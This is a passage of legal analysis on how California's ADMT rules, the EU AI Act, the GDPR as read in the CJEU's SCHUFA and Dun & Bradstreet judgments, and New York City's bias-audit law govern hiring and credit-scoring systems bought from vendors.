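California's privacy regulations on ADMT also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan describes them as narrower in scope than Colorado's law but stronger in the rights they give. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A system is not covered if a person who understands its output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Before using a covered system, a business must explain which data affect the output and how it will use the output. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their data, including its parameters and the specific output. An employer that bought its ranking system would need the vendor's help to answer, much as in Colorado. The business must also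 offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. Systems used solely to assess ability in hiring or admissions are excepted, but only if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on this exception, an employer needs some evidence about validity and bias, which Colorado no longer requires vendors to provide.

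## The EU AI Act: duties that rest on the provider's instructions

The EU AI Act's duties start before a high-risk AI system is sold, whereas Colorado's act mostly concerns what happens after a decision. EU law regulates these systems much as it does lifts or medical devices. The developer, which the EU Act calls the *provider*, must test the system, document it and declare that it meets the legal requirements. It must also give deployers *instructions for use* that explain what the system does, how well it works and how to oversee it. Deployers must follow these instructions. Most of these duties will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than EU lawmakers first planned.

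Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits. Tenant screening is not listed separately, so a landlord's software may fall outside these rules unless it assesses creditworthiness. AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, are a separate category, and the rules for them take effect later.

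Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system, according to the provider duties reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). So a firm that sells a CV ranker or a credit scorer assesses its own product, and its customers rely on that assessment.

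### What the instructions must contain

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also lists the minimum information that the instructions must contain, and several items on the list carry a qualifier. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current wording.

| The instructions must cover | Qualifier | Deployer's task that relies on it |
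|---|---|---|
| Provider's contact details | None | Reporting risks and incidents |
| Intended purpose | None | Using the system as instructed |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including the accuracy metrics | None | Monitoring; impact assessment |
| Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "known or foreseeable" | Impact assessment; deciding when to stop |
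| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "where applicable" | Explaining a decision |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" | Impact assessment; avoiding discrimination |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data | "when appropriate" | Checking input data |
| Information for interpreting the output | "where applicable" | Human oversight; explaining a decision |
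| Changes the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment | "if any" | Monitoring after updates |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None | Human oversight |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | None | Keeping the system working properly |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | "where relevant" | Keeping logs |

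A European bank or employer will therefore be entitled to accuracy figures, which Colorado's act does not guarantee. The qualifiers mostly affect information about discrimination and explanations, for which deployers depend most on the provider.

Article 13 does not specify who decides when figures for particular groups are "appropriate", so in practice the provider will decide first, and a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) may disagree later. The provider of a CV ranker would find it hard to justify leaving such figures out, because Article 10 already requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But the requirement to report figures covers groups "on which the system is intended to be used" and does not mention protected characteristics, so a provider could report separate results for graduates and experienced workers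 and omit ethnic origin.

The instructions must describe a system's capability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider that has built no way of explaining a score has no such capability to describe, so a less explainable product could come with shorter instructions. The general design requirement limits this, as does the item on human oversight, which has no qualifier. Still, a bank may be able to interpret a score of 700 as a low risk of default without knowing why a particular applicant scored 580.

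Article 13 also links the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. That section contains the deployer's general duties (Article 26) and the impact assessment (Article 27), but the right to an explanation is in another chapter (Article 86). A provider could therefore argue that it must equip deployers to oversee the system but not to explain individual results. Colorado's act has a similar gap for human review.

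### Using the system as instructed

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out most of the deployer's duties. An employer that uses an AI system to rank CVs must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions don't mention comparing selection rates for men and women, the employer could monitor the system as instructed and still miss a large gap between them.

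Following the instructions would not protect the employer from a discrimination claim, since Article 26 leaves duties under other laws intact. The employer therefore has good reason to compare selection rates even if the instructions do not require it.

Some duties apply only to what the deployer controls. To the extent that a deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A bank that chooses which account records to feed into a scoring system has more control than an employer that receives whatever applicants put in their CVs. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. A vendor that hosts the software may hold the logs instead, and providers have a matching duty to keep logs that they control. Article 26 gives the deployer no express right to a copy, so the deployer would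 need to secure one by contract.

A deployer that has reason to suspect that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This duty will rarely apply to a deployer that measures little, because it will rarely have reason to suspect a risk.

The required notices are simpler. Employers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. They must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

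Banks and other regulated financial institutions count as meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This spares them a second set of procedures, but Article 26 then gives a bank no new reason to compare outcomes between groups if its existing procedures do not.

Many deployers seem to misunderstand how much Article 26 requires of them. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser to deployers describes a common belief that the article is "the vendor's job". The adviser argues that an organisation will need evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system, which the vendor's documents cannot supply.

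### A bank's assessment of a purchased credit scorer

*Article 27* of the Act also requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all Annex III uses. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. *Recital 96* mentions education, health care, social services and housing as areas where private organisations may provide public services, so a private hospital may need to do an assessment. A city council that screens job applicants with a CV ranker must do one, but an ordinary company that uses the same ranker need not.

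In this invented example, a bank buys a credit scorer in early 2028 that has just come onto the market. The scorer gives each applicant between 0 and 1,000 points, and the bank refuses personal loans to people who score below 640. The provider tested the scorer on past loans with a cutoff of 600. Among borrowers who went on to repay, that cutoff would have excluded 9 per cent of those over 30 and 16 per cent of those under 30.

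| Element of the assessment | What the bank might write | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| (a) How the bank will use the system | "We score all applications for personal loans of up to €20,000 and refuse those below 640." | The intended purpose, which must cover such loans |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | "Three years from March 2028, with about 4,000 applications a month." | Nothing, except perhaps the system's expected lifetime |
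| (c) People likely to be affected | "Applicants and their households, especially young people and recent immigrants with short credit histories." | Little, since the bank knows its own market |
| (d) Specific risks of harm | "The scorer may refuse reliable young borrowers more often than reliable older ones." | Error rates for each group, test conditions and known risks |
| (e) Human oversight | "A loan officer reviews scores from 600 to 639 and can approve the loan." | The oversight measures and the information needed to interpret a score |
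| (f) What happens if harm occurs | "We will stop automatic refusals, review past cases and handle complaints through the credit desk." | A corrected model, if the model is at fault |

The bank depends on the provider most for information about the risks of harm, and the instructions give only part of it. At 640 the scorer will refuse more people in both age groups than at 600, and the bank cannot work out the error rates at 640 from those at 600. It can compare approval rates by age, because it knows its applicants' dates of birth, but it will not find out how many refused applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The provider could rerun its test at 640 using the past loans. Article 13 does not clearly require it to do this for each customer, so the bank would be wise to ask before signing the contract.

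If the instructions contain no figures for different groups, the bank still has to assess the risks. Article 27 requires it to take into account "the information given by the provider". Unlike Colorado's law, the article does not excuse missing details, but it does not require the bank to obtain anything further. A bank that received little information could write a short, general statement of risk and argue that it had complied.

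In similar cases, Article 27 also lets deployers rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider carried out, but a provider's assessment would probably be based on the provider's own cutoff and test population. The bank must update its assessment when one of the elements changes, and moving the cutoff from 640 to 680 would change at least the first element.

The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require it to show them to applicants, and it sets no level of risk above which the bank must abandon the scorer. The assessment therefore mainly makes the bank consider particular harms and leave a record that an authority can examine.

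The European Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the template follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a draft note on how the assessment relates to the provider's duties. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version. The 2026 amendments also allow a bank to refer to or include relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, so it does not have to write the same analysis twice. Under Article 26, deployers must already use the provider's instructions for the data protection assessment.

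*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives a more detailed method, covering planning, risk analysis and the participation of affected people. It is advice for EU-funded researchers and has no official force under the Act.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard that national authorities can exceed, whereas the duties on providers are fully harmonised across the EU. If that is right, a country could expect its public bodies to investigate risks more thoroughly, but it could not require providers to give them more information for that purpose.

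### Explaining a refusal

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of nearly any Annex III system if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

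The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. EU data protection law gives people this right for some automated decisions, so Article 86 will probably matter most when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score.

The bank must give the explanation even if its provider will not explain the scorer, because Article 86 contains no exception for that case. As in Colorado, it is uncertain how much the bank must say. The "main elements of the decision" could be only that the applicant scored 580 and the cutoff was 640, or they could also include the reasons for the 580, such as a short credit history. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, says people must receive enough insight to challenge a decision effectively. This view fits the word "meaningful" better,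 since an applicant can do little with a bare score. If the courts agree, the bank will need information that the provider must describe only "where applicable".

The bank could avoid the problem by buying a scoring system that accurately reports the main factors behind each result. It could also have a loan officer decide from the full file and record the reasons. A small lender that could do neither would still have to give the explanation.

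The Act sets no common maximum fine for breaches of Article 27 or Article 86. Each country must set its own penalties, so the consequences of giving a useless explanation may vary across the EU.

An applicant has no right to see the provider's technical documentation, but an equality body may be able to obtain it. The amended Article 77 allows authorities that protect fundamental rights to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or the deployer. An applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore learn more by complaining to an equality body than by asking the bank for an explanation.

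### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The bank would need to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether its scorer disadvantages them, but EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not in this category, so the bank can compare results for men and women, or for young and old, without needing an exception.

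The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers. The European Parliament and Council explained that deployers' actions can also cause bias. The permission already applies, although most of the rules for high-risk systems do not.

The organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must restrict access to the data, apply measures such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

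The most awkward condition for a deployer is that no other party may receive or access the data. The bank could match its applicants' ethnic origin with their scores and calculate the gap between ethnic groups itself. But it could not send the matched records to the provider, which may be the only company able to find the cause and retrain the model. It could presumably share aggregate results. An employer whose applicant records are stored on a vendor's platform has a harder problem, because it is unclear whether a vendor that only stores the data counts as another party.

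Article 4a also does not provide the data a bank would need to test for ethnic bias. The bank would have to ask applicants about their ethnic origin, and many might not answer. The regulation expressly states that Article 4a does not oblige deployers to look for bias, although providers of high-risk systems must do so. A bank may therefore test a purchased scorer for ethnic bias, but the AI Act does not require it to, even though the scorer may behave differently with the bank's customers than it did with the provider's test data.

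### Turning a chatbot into a hiring screener

A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which this can happen:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

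A bank that adjusts the scorer's cutoff within the range given in the instructions probably does not become a provider. It might become one if it retrains the scorer on its own customers' data, unless the provider planned for such retraining in the original conformity assessment. The same question would arise for an employer that helped train its hiring model, as pymetrics's customers did.

Suppose a logistics company subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot. Its HR team writes a prompt that scores CVs out of ten for warehouse jobs, and the company rejects everyone who scores below six. The chatbot's maker never offered it for hiring. The company has changed the intended purpose to one in Annex III, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must test and document the screener, assess its conformity and register it. Because the company uses the screener, it also has a deployer's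 duties.

The company can send the same CV under different names and compare the scores, set up logs and decide how recruiters will review the results, but it cannot examine the chatbot maker's training data. Article 10 may make some allowance for this, because a system developed without training a model has to meet the article's data standards only for its test data. It is unclear whether the screener qualifies, because the company did not train a model but the chatbot's maker did.

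The chatbot's maker stops being the provider of this particular system, but under Article 25(2) it must cooperate with the company. The 2026 amendments specify what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

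These terms are better than most purchasers of AI systems get, and a deployer that uses a system as sold has no equivalent right to technical access. A breach can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The maker can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. It is reasonable not to make a company support a use it has ruled out, but the exception is easy to use, since a sentence in the terms may be enough. The logistics company would then have all of a provider's duties but no claim to the documents it needs to perform them, so in practice it should not use that chatbot to screen applicants.

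The company could instead build its screener on a model rented through a programming interface. It would then be the provider, because it would have developed a high-risk system itself. Article 25(4) would require it to have a written agreement with the model's maker specifying the information, technical access and other assistance it needs to comply fully. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes this as a general cooperation rule that covers suppliers of inputs as well as operators of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of inputs and made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to the same fines.

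Article 25(4) requires a written agreement even when the supplier rules out high-risk use. But it does not specify what happens if the model's maker refuses to sign, or offers standard terms that a small customer cannot change. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. These would help a company that does not know what to ask for, but would not give it more bargaining power.

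Free and open-source tools, except general-purpose models, are exempt from the written agreement requirement. If the logistics company downloads an open general-purpose model, it may therefore need an agreement with a maker it has never dealt with.

CERRE also warns that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's roles suggest. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the makers of foundation models from fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The logistics company is both an integrator and a deployer. If it hired a consultant to adjust the model for warehouse jobs, it would also have to work out whether it or the consultant was the provider.

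### What model makers pass on

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build these models into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable the companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, but the maker may still protect its trade secrets. These duties have applied since August 2025. For models already on the market by then, makers have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments left these duties unchanged.

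Annex XII sets the minimum content. It requires a description of:

- the tasks the model should perform and the kinds of systems that can use it
- the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and the methods of distribution
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- how the model works with other software and hardware, where applicable
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
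- the technical means needed to build the model into a system
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data and how the maker curated them, where applicable

A firm that builds a CV ranker would learn from the Annex XII information whether the model can process a long CV and whether the maker permits hiring uses, but not necessarily whether the model scores the same CV differently when the name changes, because Annex XII does not require bias test results. The maker's fuller documentation under Annex XI, which authorities can request, must include methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable. The corresponding item in Annex XII omits those methods.

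The firm can argue for more, because Article 53(1)(b) also requires documentation that enables the firm to comply with the Act. It can hardly describe its ranker's known risks if it is unaware of the model's risks. The maker could reply that bias in hiring depends on the firm's prompt, which the firm can test better than anybody else. That is a fair answer for many kinds of bias, but less fair when the maker has already tested the model on CVs and found a problem.

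Makers of free and open-source models generally do not have to provide this documentation, unless the model is among the most powerful, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A firm that downloads an open model can test it thoroughly but may know less about its training data than a customer of a closed model does.

An employer that buys the finished ranker may never receive these documents. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's maker to inform the firm that builds the ranker, and Article 13 requires that firm to write instructions for the ranker as a whole, but neither requires the firm to forward the model's documentation. Colorado's August draft would require such a firm to forward it.

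The European arrangement makes some sense, because most employers have no use for a parameter count, and a good account of the ranker's performance would help them more than documents about its components. But the employer then depends on the firm to recognise which facts about the model matter. If the firm replaces the model with a newer one, the instructions need not name either model, although they must still give correct accuracy figures for the ranker.

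### Dates, guidance and systems already on sale

Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A hospital's recruitment software therefore comes under the rules eight months before the AI in its medical devices. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

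*Harmonised standards*, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, matter to deployers as well as providers. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it counts as complying with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate test. Article 13 requires accuracy metrics but does not specify which ones, so a bank choosing between two credit scorers could be given figures it cannot compare.

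Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission was supposed to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems are high-risk, but published only a draft, in May. Comments were open until 23 June, and it was not clear when a final version would follow, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the obligations of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The amended Act requires those later guidelines to cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. They could settle when group performance figures are "appropriate", and how much a company can do with a chatbot before becoming a provider.

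The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendments did not change that date. But the rules that make a system high-risk will not apply until December 2027, so a person whom a bank refuses today on the basis of an AI score would have difficulty relying on Article 86.

The delay will last longer for many existing products. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. If a CV ranker first went on sale in 2026 and its design has not changed, an employer who buys it in 2029 might receive no instructions that meet Article 13. Read literally, the exception would also free the employer from the deployer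 duties, because it covers everyone who operates such a system. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

In hiring software, the exception may not last long, because vendors update their products often. The amendments do not define a significant change in design, but Talenteria's switch to GPT-5 looks like one. The rule also gives vendors a reason to postpone major changes, including those that would make a ranker fairer. An employer that buys an older product after December 2027 should therefore ask when it first went on sale and what has changed since.

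## European court rulings on credit scores bought from outside firms

For many fully automated decisions, the right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, rather than from the AI Act. In two judgments, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out who owes the explanation when a company relies on another firm's score. In both cases, a company rejected a customer because of a credit agency's assessment, and the agency refused to say how it had calculated the result.

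Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

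Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to such a decision request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both articles bind the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

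If the CJEU had accepted the argument that SCHUFA made no decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of her score. The lender had made a decision but could not have explained the score, because lenders generally do not have that information. The CJEU considered this a gap in legal protection and a way around Article 22, so it interpreted the article broadly.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It considered the three conditions in Article 22 and read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA produced that result automatically, and it affected OQ significantly because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

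The duty to explain therefore applies to the company that holds the information. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, describes the Article 22 obligation as falling on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". A bank that automatically refuses people may still owe them an explanation of its own decision.

The ruling also cast doubt on whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, so an agency whose scores count as decisions needs an exception to produce them at all. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case, thought that only one German provision could authorise the scoring, and doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that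 a national law authorising such decisions must include safeguards, including sound statistical methods and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. An agency that relies on such a law therefore has to consider discrimination as well as how to explain its scores.

### What an explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested, contrary to the check's result, that her credit standing was very good.

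An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court said CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

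In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, but it took a different approach from the expert. The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this requirement, because most people could not use either to contest a decision.

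The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of credit profiling that tells the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. In an invented case, the agency might write: "You scored 41 and the operator requires 50. We recorded eight months at your current address. With two years there, you would have scored 53." A customer who had lived there for three years would know to dispute the recorded eight months. If the agency had used her sex, as the expert's list suggested it might have, she would be entitled to know that too, and could ask whether a man with the same history would have passed.

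This what-if explanation is much more useful than the lists of inputs that Colorado's draft rules would accept. It is also fairly easy to produce, since the agency only has to change one detail and run the calculation again. But it describes only one person's result, so CK could not have used it to find out whether the agency gave women lower scores in general or treated her neighbours the same way.

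Two parts of the ruling matter for newer AI systems. First, the controller must give an explanation even when the system is complex, so a company that scores people with a large language model cannot just reply that nobody understands the model. Second, the explanation must describe what the system actually did, so the written summaries that often come with a language model's scores would not be enough by themselves. The CJEU applied the same idea to CK's case by requiring the agency to explain any difference between the score it had sent her and the score behind the refusal.

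### Who judges a claim of secrecy

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this argument, because it generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law precludes such a general rule, because the balance between a person's right to an explanation and a company's right to its secrets depends on the case.

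A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. Secrecy may limit the answer, but it should not leave the person with no information.

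This is better than letting the company judge its own claim, as vendors largely do elsewhere. An authority can compare the explanation with the real formula, which the customer could not do even if the agency handed the formula over. The authority's staff are also bound by professional secrecy, so the agency risks less by disclosing the formula to them. But customers benefit only if they start a dispute, and few will do so over a €10 phone contract.

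### Two slow national cases

The CJEU interprets EU law, and national authorities and courts then apply it to the facts. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who dismissed the complaint in June 2020, saying that SCHUFA had not been shown to break the German scoring rules. By contrast, the Austrian authority, faced with a similar refusal, ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain.

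In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court also ruled in CK's favour, finding that the agency had infringed the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor sufficient reasons for withholding it. The judgment became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her enforcement request. The council said the agency had already explained enough, although the agency had sent her nothing further since the judgment. She had to sue again, and the CJEU answered the Vienna court's questions more than five years after the 2019 judgment.

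In both cases, the CJEU left the remaining decisions to national courts. The Wiesbaden court had to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the Vienna court had to specify what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK. The SCHUFA judgment still strengthens complainants' position against a passive regulator, because the CJEU confirmed that courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, not just check that the authority dealt with it.

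### How much reliance is enough

The CJEU set no percentage for "draws strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks did. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court referred to a score that plays a "determining role".

Suppose 1,000 applicants at each of two banks score below an agency's recommended threshold. The first bank refuses 970 of them. The second also considers income and savings, and refuses 600. The first bank's practice closely resembles that in the SCHUFA case. The second bank probably does not draw strongly on the score, although some of its 600 applicants may have been refused because of the score alone. It is hard to predict how a court would rule on a bank that falls between these two.

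The Court treated the agency's production of the score as the decision, and no human takes part in that step. A loan officer's later involvement matters only because it may show that the bank relies less on the score. If the officer signs every refusal but almost never departs from a low score, the agency has still made an automated decision. Regular approvals of people with low scores, made after the officer has read their files, are good evidence that the agency has not made such a decision.

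So the same score from the same agency could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. The agency may not know which, because the bank holds the records of how it used the score, and the applicant knows even less. An agency could require its customers to consider other information before refusing anyone, and then argue that its scores fall outside Article 22. That argument should fail if the customers ignore the clause, but proving that they do would require the banks' figures. Where a bank relies too little on the score for Article 22 to apply, Article 86 of the AI Act may eventually provide some of the missing protection.

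### Vendors that sell software instead of scores

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet hold data about the people they score, while many AI vendors supply only software. The CJEU's holding concerns a score that one controller produces from personal data and passes to another company, so its effect depends on how a vendor delivers its product.

| Arrangement | Vendor's likely role under the GDPR | Who owes the explanation | Who knows how the scoring works |
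|---|---|---|---|
| A bank buys scores from an agency with its own records | Controller | The agency, if the bank draws strongly on the score; the bank for any automated decision of its own | Agency |
| A bank sends applications to a vendor's hosted software | Processor, which handles data on the bank's behalf | The bank, if its decision is automated | Vendor |
| A bank runs a vendor's software on its own computers | Neither, if the vendor never handles the data | The bank, if its decision is automated | Vendor |

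In the second and third rows, the duty stays with the company that lacks the information. The CJEU wanted to close this gap, and an applicant could ask a court to extend the SCHUFA reasoning to these cases. The extension seems plausible for some hosted systems. In Dun & Bradstreet's case, the CJEU described the agency's profiling as carried out "on behalf of" the phone operator, which is how the GDPR normally describes a processor's work, and still required the agency to explain it. But the Court did not discuss the distinction, so the phrase is weak support for a new rule.

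The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling would be much harder to extend to a seller that never handles personal data. Such a seller is not a controller, so an applicant has no right of access against it. As worded, the GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to demand information from controllers and processors. An authority could therefore obtain the formula from a vendor that hosts the software, but might be unable to use that power against a seller of installed software. A bank that uses purchased software to refuse people automatically therefore cannot rely on the ruling to make its vendor answer questions, and needs a contract that requires the vendor to do so.

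If the bank can test the software, it can work out a what-if explanation without seeing the formula. The national court will have to decide whether that is enough, because the CJEU suggested this form of explanation as a possibility but still requires an account of the procedure actually applied.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amendment would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions under the existing exceptions. It also specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

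The member states negotiate their position in the Council of the EU, and their first draft left out the rewrite of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the omission in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), does amend the article. It still words the article as a right, but its recitals adopt the Commission's point about contracts. A bank could then defend automatic refusals as necessary for its loan contracts even if it had enough loan officers to do the work, though it would still have to offer human intervention. The draft does not define "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling would probably still stand.

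The same draft would extend the GDPR's duty of data protection by design to processors. A bank might then argue that its hosted vendor must build software that can support explanations. This argument is limited because the recitals tie the new duty to the processor's own obligations and leave the controller responsible for the rest. The extension would not affect a seller that handles no data.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that Parliament's political groups were far apart earlier that month.

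For people who suspect discrimination, the proposed change to access requests may matter more than the one to Article 22. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests, or charge for them, when people abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have used that against an applicant seeking an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim. The Council of the EU's May draft is safer for applicants because it requires a demonstrable abusive intention. However, one of its examples of abuse is a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". Gathering evidence for an honest claim should not count, but a lender facing a lawsuit would have reason to argue that it does.

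## New York City: bias audits of hiring tools that employers did not build

New York City's Local Law 144 requires figures about groups, whereas an explanation under the GDPR covers one person's result. The law bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others needed one.

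### Who arranges the audit and who has the data

The law covers *automated employment decision tools*. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists the conditions for using one: a bias audit less than a year old, public information about that audit, and notice to the candidates or employees concerned. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

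All these duties fall on employers and employment agencies. Vendors have no duties under the law because the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. The employer chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit, although the auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) suggests that future laws should stop companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion.

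Vendors are often involved in the audits. Some publish audits of their own products, and some employers post the same report as their vendor. *Null Compliance* found reports from 18 employers, but only 13 of the reports were distinct.

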